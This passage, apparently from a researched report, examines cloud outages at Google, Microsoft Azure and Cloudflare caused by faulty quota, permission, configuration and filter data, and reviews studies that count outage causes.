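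The repair then caused a second outage. At 00:07 engineers finished reopening the accounts for several heavily used extensions in the East US region. These extensions rely on managed identities, accounts that Azure gives to machines and programs so they can authenticate without a stored password. Hours of blocked work resumed at once and sent a surge of requests to the managed-identity service, which began to fail at 00:08. Other systems automatically retried their failed requests, which pushed the service in East US past its limits. Azure's routing redirected the retries to West US and overloaded the service there too.

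Engineers added some capacity by 00:50 and a larger amount by 02:00, but each time the growing backlog of retries overwhelmed it. At 03:55 they began to remove all traffic from the service so that its machines could recover without load. They let requests back in gradually from 04:25, and the backlog was gone by 06:05, twelve hours after the job had started.

The managed-identity service's own data was correct throughout, but the service failed when correcting wrong data elsewhere released many waiting requests at once. Microsoft had validated the repair in a test region, where it could confirm that storage was readable again. That region had too little traffic to test what would happen when several hours of postponed work arrived together.

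### An empty value read as "all", February 2026

Cloudflare's outage later that month involved internet addresses instead of permissions, but there too a program acted on a central record, and the change took effect across the network immediately. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of addresses, called prefixes. Cloudflare announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic for these addresses, and if it withdraws the announcement, users can no longer reach them.

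On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare introduced an automatic task to remove prefixes that customers no longer wanted, a job staff had done by hand. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) includes the faulty request and the server code that answered it. The first line below shows how the request ended. The second shows the form the server probably expected, according to the reconstruction in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Hochstein, 2026).

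```
prefixes?pending_delete
prefixes?pending_delete=true
```

The server looked up the value of `pending_delete` and got an empty string. Its code applied the filter only if the value was not empty, so it skipped the filter and returned every customer prefix. The task treated the reply as a list of prefixes to delete and started deleting them.

Hochstein, who writes about software failures, first assumed that a programmer had forgotten to narrow the query, a mistake he has seen several times. On a closer reading, he found that the programmer had named the filter, but the two programs had different rules for switching it on. This kind of mismatch is harder to catch in review because the request looks correct.

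Cloudflare's engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow to remove a prefix, and the tests passed. They had no test in which the task changed customer data on its own, and the mock data in the trial environment did not expose the fault. The code was in the code base for 15 days before it went live.

The task began deleting prefixes at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer shut it down at 18:46. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes, or 25%. The rest remained only because the task worked through the list gradually. At about 22 prefixes a minute, withdrawing them all would have taken a little over three hours.

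Recovery took longer because the task had also deleted related records. For about 800 prefixes, Cloudflare only had to repeat the announcement. About 300 others had lost the records that tie addresses to a Cloudflare product, so engineers had to send a new configuration to every machine on the network's edge, finishing at 23:03. At 19:19, Cloudflare had advised customers to restore their prefixes themselves through its dashboard. Laravel (2026), whose cloud hosting service uses its own prefixes on Cloudflare, tried this at about 19:40 and found the option locked. Its connection was fully restored at 21:57, after an outage of about three and a quarter hours.

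### When the rules cannot be read at all

Azure Resource Manager, the gateway for management requests on Azure, authorizes each request against policies in a database that Microsoft copies to every region. On 8 December 2025, an automatic process replaced the key Resource Manager used to open that database in Azure Government, the separate cloud for American public agencies. The policies were intact, but Resource Manager could no longer fetch them, and management requests failed in all the government regions for three hours and nine minutes. The regional copies did not help because the key change affected access to all of them.

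Microsoft's staff were supposed to change this key by hand after moving traffic to another one, but someone had left automatic replacement on when registering the key with its management system. According to Microsoft, the same fault had hit Azure's separate cloud in China about three hours earlier. The two clouds had different keys on independent timers, but engineers had created both keys on the same day in February 2025, so both timers ran out on the same day.

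Local copies of configuration data helped some Azure gateways recover from an incident on 30 September 2026. These ExpressRoute gateways, which connect customers' private networks to the cloud, restarted during an update and could not get their configuration from an overloaded control plane. Microsoft reported that after about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they loaded the last known good configuration from their own storage and reconnected, while other management operations remained unreliable for hours. A similar copy of the authorization policies might have kept Resource Manager working during its outage, but it would also have preserved any permission that an administrator had removed after the copy was made.

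### What zero, blank and empty meant

In several of these outages, software received a value that might have meant either "none" or "unknown". The programs that produced and read the data had no shared convention for telling the two apart.

| Outage | What the reader received | Actual situation | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2020 | Usage of 0 | A busy service with a faulty usage report | Cut the quota |
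| Google, May 2021 | Lists with members missing | An incomplete snapshot | Treated the members as removed |
| Google, June 2025 | Blank fields in a policy | Google called the blanks unintended | Crashed |
| Azure Government, December 2025 | No policies | Intact policies behind a new key | Failed management requests |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A filter with an empty value | A request for prefixes due for removal | Returned every prefix |

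Many programs report zero usage both when nobody uses a service and when they have failed to measure its usage. Similarly, a name can be absent from an access list because an administrator revoked the person's access or because the list was cut short. The consequences depend on how the program reading the data interprets missing data. In the December 2020 and May 2021 incidents, software responded to missing data by reducing what users were allowed, so legitimate users lost resources or access. At Cloudflare, a request for a few items returned thousands because the software interpreted a missing value as "no restriction".

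The fault in the data was clear in the March 2020 outage, where the old permissions had expired but were otherwise complete and valid. In the Azure outage of February 2026, the target list was wrong, but Microsoft did not say whether an exemption was missing from it, out of date or incorrect.

A crash is easy to notice, and when Google's software crashed in June 2025, its engineers found the cause in ten minutes. They took about 20 minutes to trace the December 2020 outage to the zero and about 40 to trace the May 2021 outage to the shortened lists. Cloudflare's engineers took 50 minutes to stop the deletions, and Microsoft's took more than three hours to stop the storage job. Five outages of different severity are too few to establish a rule, but the order fits the idea that wrong data is harder to diagnose when the software appears to be working.

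Programmers can avoid part of the problem by representing "unknown" as a separate value that the program refuses to act on. They can also limit the size of a single change. A size check would probably have flagged a busy service whose usage fell to zero, an access list that suddenly lost many of its members, and a cleanup task that selected every prefix. It might also have flagged the bulk update of March 2020, although nothing in Google's report suggests that the update was a mistake. Such a limit would also delay legitimate changes, such as when an administrator needs to revoke thousands of permissions at once after a break-in.

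Operators can also compare a copy with its source. According to Google, a faulty synchronization job in a Google Workspace incident wrote invalid or empty account information to a secondary store, while the primary record stayed correct. Comparing the two would have revealed the empty entries. This check would not have helped in December 2020, when the system that supplied the usage figure was wrong.

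### What an operator's report can establish

An operator has the logs, the code and the engineers who made the change, so its report is usually the best evidence of what triggered an outage and the order in which the failures followed. The evidence is strongest when outsiders can check the reasoning. Cloudflare published the request and the code that misread it, so Hochstein could trace the fault himself. Google's account of May 2021 takes only a few sentences to describe how several checks interacted, so readers have to guess at some of the steps.

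Even the reported sequence of events can change as an operator learns more. In its first notice and preliminary review, Microsoft dated the start of the storage problem to 19:46 UTC on 2 February. The final review moved the start to 18:03, which lengthened that part of the outage by an hour and 43 minutes. In the preliminary review, Microsoft attributed the rapid spread across regions to the synchronization problem. It did not name the defect in the health assessment until the final review. That defect explains why the safeguard failed, and it matters more than the synchronization problem to anyone who relies on staged rollouts. In its first notices, Microsoft also treated the overload of the managed-identity service as a separate incident, though it mentioned that the overload followed the repair of an earlier outage.

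Durations need checking too. IsDown's *Google Cloud Infrastructure Components Incident #20013* (2020) preserves Google's preliminary statement on the December 2020 outage, which gives 50 minutes instead of 47, a difference that rounding explains. Cloudflare says its February outage lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its own timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, exactly an hour less. As for scope, Google published error rates for most products in March 2020 and May 2021, whereas Microsoft listed the affected services in February 2026 without saying what share of requests failed.

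Reports also tend to include little detail about recovery. Hochstein wanted to know whether Cloudflare's engineers already had a tool for restoring the deleted records on every machine or had to improvise one, but the company's account doesn't include this. The answer would matter to other operators because restoring the records took up much of the outage.

The largest gap in the public incident reports concerns faults that never became outages. Google wrote in 2020 that its safety checks "prevent many unintended quota changes", but it gave no number. Its report would look the same whether the checks stop 999 of every 1,000 bad changes, in which case an outage is a rare exception, or only one in two, in which case another would be likely soon. Without data on those faults, a report can show that a particular check was missing, but not how often that check would have caught a real error or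 blocked a valid change.

Differences in reporting also make companies hard to compare. Hochstein considers Cloudflare's public incident reports the most detailed in the industry, and the company publishes them even for fairly small outages. Its faults are therefore unusually well documented, which is little evidence that it has more of them than its competitors.

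## Incident reports: new rules or quota values that crashed the enforcement software

New data can also stop the program that applies it, as the blank fields did to Service Control in June 2025. Six other outages between 2012 and 2025 were similar. Two began in Google's quota systems, and the other four hit Cloudflare and Microsoft networks that filter or direct traffic to customers' websites. In at least three of the six, a format check would have found no error in the new data.

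### Chrome browsers told to slow down, December 2012

Chrome Sync keeps a user's bookmarks and settings the same on several devices. According to Softpedia's *Google Cloud Outage Leads to Chrome Crash Epidemic*, its servers relied on Google's company-wide quota service, which limited how many requests servers could make. On 10 December 2012 the quota service became overloaded after a faulty change to load balancing. As a precaution, the Sync servers sent every browser a command to throttle, or slow down, the syncing of every type of data. Some versions of Chrome did not support all of those types, and The H Open (2012) reported that these versions crashed when they received the command.

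Chrome could cope with a Sync outage, so the servers would probably have done less harm by not responding at all than by sending this order. They imposed the strictest limit when they could not get a normal response from the quota service, in effect failing closed. Google's current rule for rate limits in its services would have had them let the browsers continue syncing at the usual rate.

The public account comes largely from a forum post by Tim Steele, a Google engineer, which 9to5Google and other outlets quoted. He did not say how many browsers crashed or how fast the order spread. BGR (2012) reported that the disruption to Chrome and Gmail lasted 40 minutes. Google soon fixed the servers, but the bug remained in browsers on users' computers until the company could release a corrected version.

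### A quota change that froze Google's network controls, February 2021

A Google Cloud customer's machines communicate over a private network that can span many regions. Global components of the control plane send the network's settings to controllers in each region, and automated tools enforce limits on what the network may contain. Google Cloud (2021) explained that lowering some of these limits makes the software remove resources that no longer fit, while raising them makes it retry requests it had rejected for lack of quota.

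On 12 February 2021, Google was handling routine changes to quotas for peering, which links one private network to another. While retrying old requests, the control plane hit a latent bug and stopped processing new ones. A quota increase presumably triggered the bug, since only an increase leads to retries. Nothing in Google's account suggests that the new value was wrong.

The software froze instead of crashing, and requests waited until they timed out. In most regions, up to 15% of network control operations failed. In us-central1, the failure rate reached 50% for more than an hour. At the worst point, 98% of requests to create or change global load balancers failed, compared with 6.3% of attempts to create a Cloud SQL database.

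Machines that were already running kept their connections unless someone changed them or Google moved them. Google routinely moves running machines from one physical host to another, and machines moved that afternoon arrived without working network settings, so a machine could lose its connection even if the customer had changed nothing. At 16:45 Pacific time Google told customers that existing configurations should be unaffected, and by 17:50 it had added a warning about moved machines. Its engineers also paused such moves worldwide.

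A restart could end this outage, unlike the crash loop of June 2025, because the bug appeared only when the control plane processed a quota change, not when it loaded existing quotas at startup. Engineers restarted the control plane in stages and froze quota changes to keep the bug from returning. The outage ended at 18:55, after 4 hours and 4 minutes, and staff worked through the weekend to install a permanent fix.

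### A firewall pattern that exhausted the processors, July 2019

Cloudflare's web application firewall checks web requests against patterns typical of attacks. Because attackers quickly exploit newly published weaknesses, the company's engineers handled 476 change requests for the firewall's rules in the 60 days to early July 2019, about one every three hours. At 13:42 UTC on 2 July, an automatic process deployed a minor change to the rules against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants hostile code in a web page. Web traffic through Cloudflare collapsed within minutes. In *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, Graham-Cumming (2019) recalls a colleague telling him that the company had lost 80% of its traffic.

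One new rule contained a regular expression, a compact description of the text to look for. Graham-Cumming reduced its harmful part to this:

```
.*.*=.*
```

Each `.*` matches any run of characters, including an empty one, so the pattern means "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The matching program guesses how to divide the text between the first two wildcards. If the guess fails, it goes back and tries another division, which programmers call backtracking. Graham-Cumming counted the steps for short texts:

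| Text | Steps to find a match |
|---|---|
| `x=x` | 23 |
| `x=xx` | 33 |
| `x=xxx` | 45 |
| `x=` followed by twenty x's | 555 |

All four counts fit the formula *n*² + 7*n* + 15, where *n* is the number of characters after the equals sign. The number of steps grows roughly with the square of the length, reaching about a million for a thousand characters. Cloudflare's servers had to do this work for ordinary web requests.

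The rule had passed every check that Cloudflare required. A colleague approved it, and automated tests confirmed that the firewall still blocked attacks and let harmless requests through. The tests did not measure processor use, and they took no longer to run than before. Engineers had also planned to run the rule in "simulate" mode, in which the firewall applies it to real traffic but blocks nothing. This prevents a faulty rule from blocking legitimate requests, but the servers still have to run the pattern. An older safeguard against excessive processor use would have helped, but someone had mistakenly removed it a few weeks earlier while rewriting the firewall to use less processing power.

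Cloudflare tested new software over hours or days, first on its own employees' traffic, then on some nonpaying customers' traffic and then at three more locations. Firewall rules skipped these stages and went out through a system called Quicksilver, which delivered 99% of changes to all of Cloudflare's machines worldwide within 2.29 seconds.

Visitors got error pages because the overloaded processors could not handle their requests, so the firewall had failed closed, although nobody had designed it to. By 14:00 engineers knew that the firewall was responsible, and at 14:02 they proposed turning it off worldwide with a switch built for the purpose. Reaching the switch took five more minutes because the outage had disabled their login system, which was another Cloudflare product, and they were unfamiliar with the procedure for getting around it. Some had also lost their credentials because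 a security rule disabled them for people who rarely used the control panel. Traffic was normal at 14:09, 27 minutes after the change.

The firewall stayed off until 14:52 while engineers tested a repair in one city. For about 45 minutes, Cloudflare chose to fail open on these rules while its other protections kept running. Undoing the rule by the planned method would have taken longer because it required two complete builds of the firewall.

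### A file that outgrew its reader, November 2025

Cloudflare's bot detection uses a model to score each request on whether a person or a program seems to have sent it. The model reads a file of "features", the traits it uses to judge a request. A database query generates this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare distributes it across its whole network so the model can keep up with new bots. On 18 November 2025 the query began to produce a file too large for the software that read it, as Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*.

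The cause was a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC, which let users see the descriptions of some underlying tables they could already read. The query selected a table's columns by table name without specifying the database, so after the change it returned two sets of columns and wrote duplicates into the file.

Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles incoming web traffic, reserved memory for 200 features. The normal file had about 60, and the faulty one had more than 200. Prince writes that the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, but does not explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy does not affect the diagnosis, because restoring an earlier file ended the main failure.

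Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one, and the two failed differently. The new proxy correctly detected that the file exceeded the limit, but its code called `unwrap`, which stops the program when there is an error, so visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which customers' rules treated as a sign of a bot. Websites on the old proxy that used the score to block bots therefore turned away real people, but those that didn't use it were unaffected.

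Engineers introduced the permission change to one part of the database at a time, but this did not limit the damage because each new file still went to the whole network. If the query ran on an updated part of the database, every location received a bad file, and five minutes later it might receive a good one. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which looked to Cloudflare's staff like an attack. Their suspicion grew when their status page, which was hosted elsewhere, also went down by coincidence.

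At 13:05 engineers routed two important products around the new proxy, which reduced the errors. They stopped generating new files at 14:24 and had an old one in place worldwide by 14:30. So many users then tried to log in to Cloudflare's dashboard that it performed poorly from 14:40 to about 15:30. Everything was working again at 17:06. In a December post on its repair plans, Cloudflare (2025) said the main failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but Prince's timeline shows just over three hours between the first errors and the corrected file.

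### A kill switch that set off a bug, December 2025

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was responding to a serious vulnerability in React, a toolkit for building websites, by gradually increasing how much of each request its firewall inspected, from the first 128 kilobytes to the first megabyte. Engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size, and they turned it off because nobody needed it at the time. According to Cloudflare's incident report (2025), that command went out through a system that reached every server within seconds, and it made part of the network return errors.

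The command used a kill switch, a bypass switch for individual rules. Engineers had used it several times before and followed the standard procedure. They had never applied it to a rule with the action "execute", which makes the firewall run a second set of rules. The firewall correctly skipped the second set but then tried to file its results. In simplified form, the faulty code was:

```
if rule.action == "execute" then
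    rule.execute.results = ...    -- skipped, so rule.execute does not exist
```

The mistake resembles Service Control's null pointer error and had been in the code for years. It affected customers who were still on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's standard firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic, and nearly every request to their sites failed.

Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50 UTC, three minutes after the command went out. Engineers reversed the command at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal a minute later. The fast distribution system spread the fault but also kept the outage to 25 minutes. Cloudflare had begun planning staged rollouts for such changes after the November outage but had not finished the work.

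The company pointed out that strongly typed programming languages prevent this kind of mistake, and that its new proxy, written in Rust, one such language, did not have the bug. Its November outage weakens that argument, because the Rust program crashed while the old one kept running, though with wrong scores. A language can force programmers to handle a possible error, but they can still choose to handle it by stopping the program.

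Kill switches are still worth having. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) argues that every system eventually behaves in unexpected ways, and that operators then need a way to change it while it runs. Google's red button stopped the crashes in most regions in June 2025. But a switch adds its own code paths, so engineers have to test it on each kind of rule it can turn off.

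### A crash that came after the health checks, October 2025

Microsoft's Azure Front Door directs and filters web traffic at more than 210 locations. When customers change their settings, the control plane translates the settings into data for the servers. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe how Microsoft rolled out this data in stages, starting at test locations and continuing in widening waves, with a check for errors and delays at every stage. The whole rollout was meant to take five to ten minutes. On 29 October 2025, harmful data passed every stage, and Front Door failed worldwide.

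A sequence of customer changes, processed by two versions of the control plane, produced data that the servers could not handle safely. Microsoft called the customers' changes valid, according to the summary in Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025).

The crash came late because a server reports success before its old settings are deleted. The server loads the new settings and uses them for new requests, while requests already in progress finish under the old ones. It reports success at this point, so the rollout can move on. A master process deletes the old settings afterwards, and the bug was in the code that tracks whether any request still uses them. By the time master processes began to crash, the new settings had reached every location, and the rollout system had saved them as the last known good configuration for automatic rollbacks.

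The health checks measured the right thing but ran too early. Microsoft had a related problem in September 2026, when its update system marked restarted ExpressRoute gateways as healthy before they had restored their routes. The system then updated their backups, which left some customers with no working gateway.

When the master process crashed, all the processes serving traffic on the same machine went down too. Consistent with this, ThousandEyes (2025) observed immediate refusals and broken connections in its tests, rather than the slowly rising delays typical of overload. Traffic also became unevenly distributed across the remaining servers as others dropped out, according to a Microsoft statement quoted by The Stack.

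The incident began at 15:41 UTC. According to InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (Tiwari et al., 2025), engineers blocked further changes at 17:30 and started to send out a last known good configuration at 17:40. The latest snapshot contained the harmful data, so they must have used an older or corrected version, but the article does not describe how they obtained it.

Even with good data, the servers were slow to return. A later post in the same series, *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), explains that a server could normally restart in about an hour from translated settings stored on its own disk. A defect in the recovery process had marked those settings as unusable, so each server had to fetch and translate the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers again, which took about four and a half hours. Microsoft declared the outage over at 00:05, after 8 hours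 and 24 minutes.

In an early review quoted by InfoQ, Microsoft wrote that a software defect had let the deployment bypass its safety checks. In December, its engineers wrote that the data had passed those checks. The correction matters to other operators because closing a bypass would not have prevented a crash that happened after the last check. A bypass did cause a smaller outage on 9 October. The protection system had blocked some harmful data, but engineers bypassed it during a manual cleanup, and the data reached servers mainly in Europe and Africa.

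### Which cases resemble June 2025

A latent bug played a part in all six outages. The July 2019 case fits least well, because the harmful pattern was itself new and the older fault was that the software didn't limit how long a pattern could take. This section includes only outages in which new data broke the software, so it can't be used to estimate how common such bugs are. Three of the six outages also come from one company, Cloudflare.

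Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, which involved an oversized file, is the closest match. In both outages, defective data spread rapidly through the whole network and crashed a program that hit a condition its programmers had not handled properly. The February 2021 outage is closer in subject because it also began with a quota change, but its data was apparently sound.

Different faults needed different safeguards. A test for blank fields would have prevented the crash in June 2025, and a limit on file size applied before distribution would have prevented the one in November. Neither check would have caught the faults triggered by a higher peering quota, a correctly written firewall pattern or a valid command to turn off a rule. To find those, engineers would have had to run the data on the real software first and monitor the right things. Cloudflare's tests in 2019 ran the pattern but did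 not measure processor use. Microsoft's rollout in October 2025 used live servers but continued before they had finished processing the data.

The Front Door incident also differs most clearly from the June 2025 incident, because its data went out in stages. The stages gave no protection because the crash came after the observation period had ended.

### What a traffic filter can and cannot stand in for

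Cloudflare's firewall and Azure Front Door share the features that made Google's June 2025 outage possible, although they are not permission systems. Every request has to pass through them, and they depend on rules that operators distribute centrally and much faster than code. Cloudflare also published some of the code, or the error message it produced, so outsiders can examine its fault more closely than Google's.

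The comparison is weakest when it comes to recovery. Cloudflare could leave its firewall rules off for 45 minutes because customers' websites still had their own logins and other defenses. Switching off authorization for that long could expose every private file on a platform. Switching off quota checks is closer to switching off the firewall rules.

A day-old bot-detection file is nearly as useful as the current one, but day-old permissions carry the security risk that Google took in March 2020. Quotas also depend on a running count of what each customer already uses, which a filter that judges each request separately does not need. This kind of bookkeeping caused the retries that froze Google's network controls in February 2021.

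The visible damage is also hard to compare. A broken traffic filter immediately cuts off a website's visitors, while a control-plane failure often doesn't affect machines that are already running. Cloudflare's 25-minute outage in December 2025 and Google's four-hour outage in February 2021 therefore caused different kinds of harm.

| Outage | What went out | Speed | Checks beforehand | How the software failed | Open or closed | Reversal |
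|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome Sync, December 2012 | An order to throttle all data types | Not published | Not published | Browsers crashed | Closed: servers imposed the strictest limit | Google repaired the servers, then the browser code |
| Google Cloud, February 2021 | Changes to peering quotas | Not published | Not published | Network control plane froze | Closed for changes; most existing connections continued | Staged restart and a freeze on quota changes |
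| Cloudflare, July 2019 | A firewall pattern | Seconds | Human approval and automated tests | Processors ran out of capacity | Closed, then open once engineers turned the firewall off | Global off switch, then a tested repair |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | An oversized bot-detection file | Rapid; a new file every five minutes | None described before distribution | New proxy crashed; old proxy scored all traffic as zero | Closed on the new proxy; on the old one, closed where customers blocked bots | An earlier file and a restart |
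| Cloudflare, December 2025 | A command to turn off test rules | Seconds | Standard procedure, but no staged rollout | Old proxy hit a missing value | Closed | Engineers reversed the command |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Data generated from customers' settings | Five to ten minutes by design, in stages | Health checks at every stage | Master processes crashed after a delay | Closed | A good configuration, then a slow rebuild on each server |

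## Studies that count the causes of many cloud outages

Incident reports show how bad policy data can stop a cloud platform. To measure how often this happens compared with power cuts, network faults or ordinary bugs, researchers have to collect many outages and sort them by cause. In *Cloud Uptime Archive*, Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) recorded both the cause of each outage and how many regions it affected, so their count is the most relevant to failures of a global enforcement layer. They found that configuration errors caused most of the outages that hit several regions.

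### Configuration errors across regions

The archive contains data from 2007 to 2024, taken from operators' status pages, user complaints on sites such as Downdetector, and the number of people playing certain online games. Users and operators often disagree about what counts as an outage. When Talluri and colleagues compared complaints with status pages, they found complaints during four of the five failures that GitHub called major, but during only two of the four that AWS called major. Many minor failures on the status pages matched no complaints.

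Complaints don't show why a service failed, so the researchers took causes from the reports that Google Cloud and Azure published in 2020. They sorted the outages by hand into seven classes: configuration errors, code bugs, heavy load, network faults, side effects of maintenance, failures of individual machines or clusters, and external causes. They left out AWS because it gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events.

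Configuration errors were by far the most common cause of multi-region outages. In single-region outages, they were one of several leading causes, along with heavy load and failing machines when one service failed, and network faults and maintenance when several did. This pattern would be expected if regions isolate failures as intended, because a broken power supply or network switch usually affects only one region, while replication can copy a wrong setting to all of them.

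The sample behind this result is small. Operators gave no cause for 122 outages, or 45.69%, which implies a total of 267. The researchers excluded these and nine more that lacked other details, leaving about 136 outages to divide among two companies, seven causes and several levels of impact. The ranking could change if the unexplained outages had a different mix of causes.

The "configuration" class also covers much more than quota and permission data, and none of the seven classes is specific to such data. Two of Google's outages from 2020 show how hard these failures are to classify. A researcher could reasonably call the March permission outage a load problem or a code bug, because it began with a bulk update that ran cache servers out of memory. The December outage, in which software cut a quota because of a false usage figure, looks more like a configuration error. The configuration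 class therefore probably misses some policy outages and includes many errors unrelated to policy data.

### What earlier studies counted

*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) covers 597 outages at 32 popular internet services from 2009 to 2015. The researchers identified them from 1,247 news stories and operators' reports found through web searches. Upgrades accounted for 16% of the known causes, network faults and bugs for 15% each, and misconfiguration for 10%.

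Those percentages are shares of cause labels, since one outage could have several labels. Misconfiguration played a part in 34 of the 242 outages with a known cause, or 14%. The other 355 outages had no known cause, so misconfiguration's share of all 597 could be anywhere from 6%, if it played a part in none of those 355, to 65%, if it played a part in all of them.

Policy failures could also be counted under other labels. For example, Gunawi and colleagues filed some failures of login and quota-check servers under "server". They labeled 13 outages with both bugs and misconfiguration, which tied for the most common pair of causes. Those outages may resemble the one in June 2025, when data triggered a latent bug, but the pair also covers bugs that corrupted a configuration.

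Two years earlier, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, examined how such faults turn into outages. They randomly sampled 198 severe failures from the bug trackers of five widely used data storage and processing systems. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it incorrectly.

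Cloudflare's crash of November 2025 fits this description well because its new proxy detected that a file was too large and then stopped the whole program. The Google crash of June 2025 fits less well because Google mentioned poor error handling but did not mention the program mishandling an earlier warning.

The 92% figure doesn't apply to cloud outages in general. Bug trackers mainly record software faults, and users report misconfigurations more often in discussion forums, which Yuan and colleagues did not study. Also, 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures occurred in one database, HBase.

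The same study also found that a configuration change helped trigger 23% of the 198 failures, and that about 70% of those changes were valid. Many of the valid changes turned on rarely used features. A format check would have accepted the valid changes, and probably also the peering quotas of February 2021.

Google's engineers have published counts based on internal records, which avoid some of the gaps in news coverage. In *Evolve or Die*, Govindan, Minei and colleagues (2016) analyzed all 103 post-mortems, or internal incident reports, that Google had written about its network failures over two years. In nearly 70 cases, a management operation such as a software rollout or router upgrade was in progress on the part of the network that failed. Govindan and colleagues noted that the operation was not always the cause.

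*CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024), a later study from Google, does make the causal claim. It attributes at least 58% of outages in the company's data center networks since 2018 to management operations. Together, the two studies are good evidence that changes to a system are a major source of outages even at a very experienced operator. But they cover all kinds of network work, including hardware repairs, and give no separate figure for quotas or permissions.

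### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, used Microsoft's internal incident database, so their sample did not depend on what the company chose to publish. They studied incidents in its generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 and sorted the most severe ones by cause:

| Cause | Share of high-severity incidents |
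|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Code bugs | 21.5% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| Operation errors | 12.7% |

The configuration class includes a group of missing settings and fixed limits, such as a maximum prompt size, that could restrict the service when traffic surged. This group made up 5.0% of the incidents and is the closest to a quota problem, but it also contains timeouts and disabled settings. Chen and colleagues classed expired credentials, which can block authentication, as operation errors. They selected only incidents with a detailed root cause, so unexplained ones are missing here too. Microsoft did not let them publish the number of incidents, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

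*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent collection of public reports, with 950 from Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and the software company Atlassian. The researchers built it to test how well language models identify causes, not to estimate how common each cause is. Many of the reports they first gathered contained little more than a notice that the problem was over.

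Any public count also depends strongly on companies' willingness to report outages. Atlassian supplied 429 of the reports in the collection, while Tran and colleagues excluded AWS because it had only 17, though these were thorough. Atlassian surely does not fail 25 times as often as AWS. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019) had already reported that cloud providers commonly said little or nothing about their failures and sometimes did not admit to them.

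### The largest outages of 2026

Headlines give a different picture from the studies. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) listed the year's major failures in CRN, a trade magazine for technology resellers. The table below classifies them, using CRN's earlier list, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026), as a further source.

| Outage | Reported cause | Class | Faulty quota or permission data? |
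|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November | A server update, a hidden bug and reduced capacity | Software and load | No |
| AWS in the Middle East, March | Drone strikes | War damage | No |
| Cloudflare, February | A cleanup job read an empty value as "all" | Misread data | No, but similar |
| Google Cloud in London, October | A cable fault, then a misconfigured power controller | Power | No |
| AWS in northern Virginia, May | Overheating after a cooling failure | Cooling | No |
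| Google Gemini, June | A database design that concentrated traffic on a few machines | Load | No |
| Microsoft, two outages in a row, January | An outside network, then servers that did not handle traffic properly | Network and infrastructure | No |
| Microsoft 365 | Unclassified | Unclassified | Unknown |
| Anthropic's Claude, August | Unclassified | Unclassified | Unknown |
| Verizon, January | None given | Unclassified | Unknown |

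None of the seven entries with a known cause began with faulty quota or permission data. Cloudflare's outage comes closest, but the faulty data was about internet addresses.

The classification of Haranas's entry "Microsoft Back-To-Back Outages" is uncertain. The entry probably refers to the outages on 21 and 22 January, because in July CRN described those as back-to-back. If it refers to Azure's consecutive outages of 2 and 3 February, the list contains one clear case of wrongly applied access rules.

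The London outage is another example of how broad the term "configuration" is. Power failed because of a fault in an underground cable, and Google also blamed misconfigured logic in an electrical controller. A researcher could classify the outage as a configuration error, although the misconfiguration was unrelated to the rules that a policy-checking service reads.

The list is a poor guide to how common policy outages are, because it favors failures that the public notices. CRN left Azure's twelve hours of trouble in February out of its July list but included a power failure in the US Virgin Islands. Customers who can't create new machines attract less attention than millions of people without email or phone service. Policy outages can also be rare on such a list and still be serious. In July, CRN ranked the Cloudflare outage caused by a misread value as the most damaging of the year to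 that point.

### The missing denominator

To judge how risky policy changes are, an operator would want to know this rate:

outages caused by policy changes ÷ total number of policy changes

Public sources give only a minimum count of outages involving quota or permission data, since some smaller ones may never have become public. Google reported at least five that affected multiple regions between March 2020 and June 2025, or about one a year.

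The total number of operations is harder to find than the number of failures. Govindan and colleagues reported 58 network operations in a typical week (some copies of the paper show 585 because a footnote number runs into the figure), which suggests about 6,000 over the two years of the study. Dividing the nearly 70 failures by 6,000 gives a little over 1%, but the researchers warned against this calculation. Google wrote a post-mortem only for the first occurrence of each kind of failure, so the failure count leaves out repeats and makes the rate too low. The total also leaves out some automated operations, which makes the rate too high, and nobody outside Google can tell which error is larger.

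Cloudflare had 476 requests for firewall changes in the 60 days up to its outage of July 2019. People examined this period because of the outage, so it may not be typical. If earlier months had just as many changes and no such outage, an outage rate of 1 in 476 would be too high.

The average rate of outages per ordinary permission change must be tiny. At its measured peak in 2018, Google's Zanzibar system would handle 15 million changes in ten minutes. But most of these were probably small edits, such as sharing a document with a colleague. Their safety is little evidence of how risky it is to update group memberships in bulk, cut a quota automatically or add a record with a new kind of field. A useful rate would have to count these kinds of change separately.

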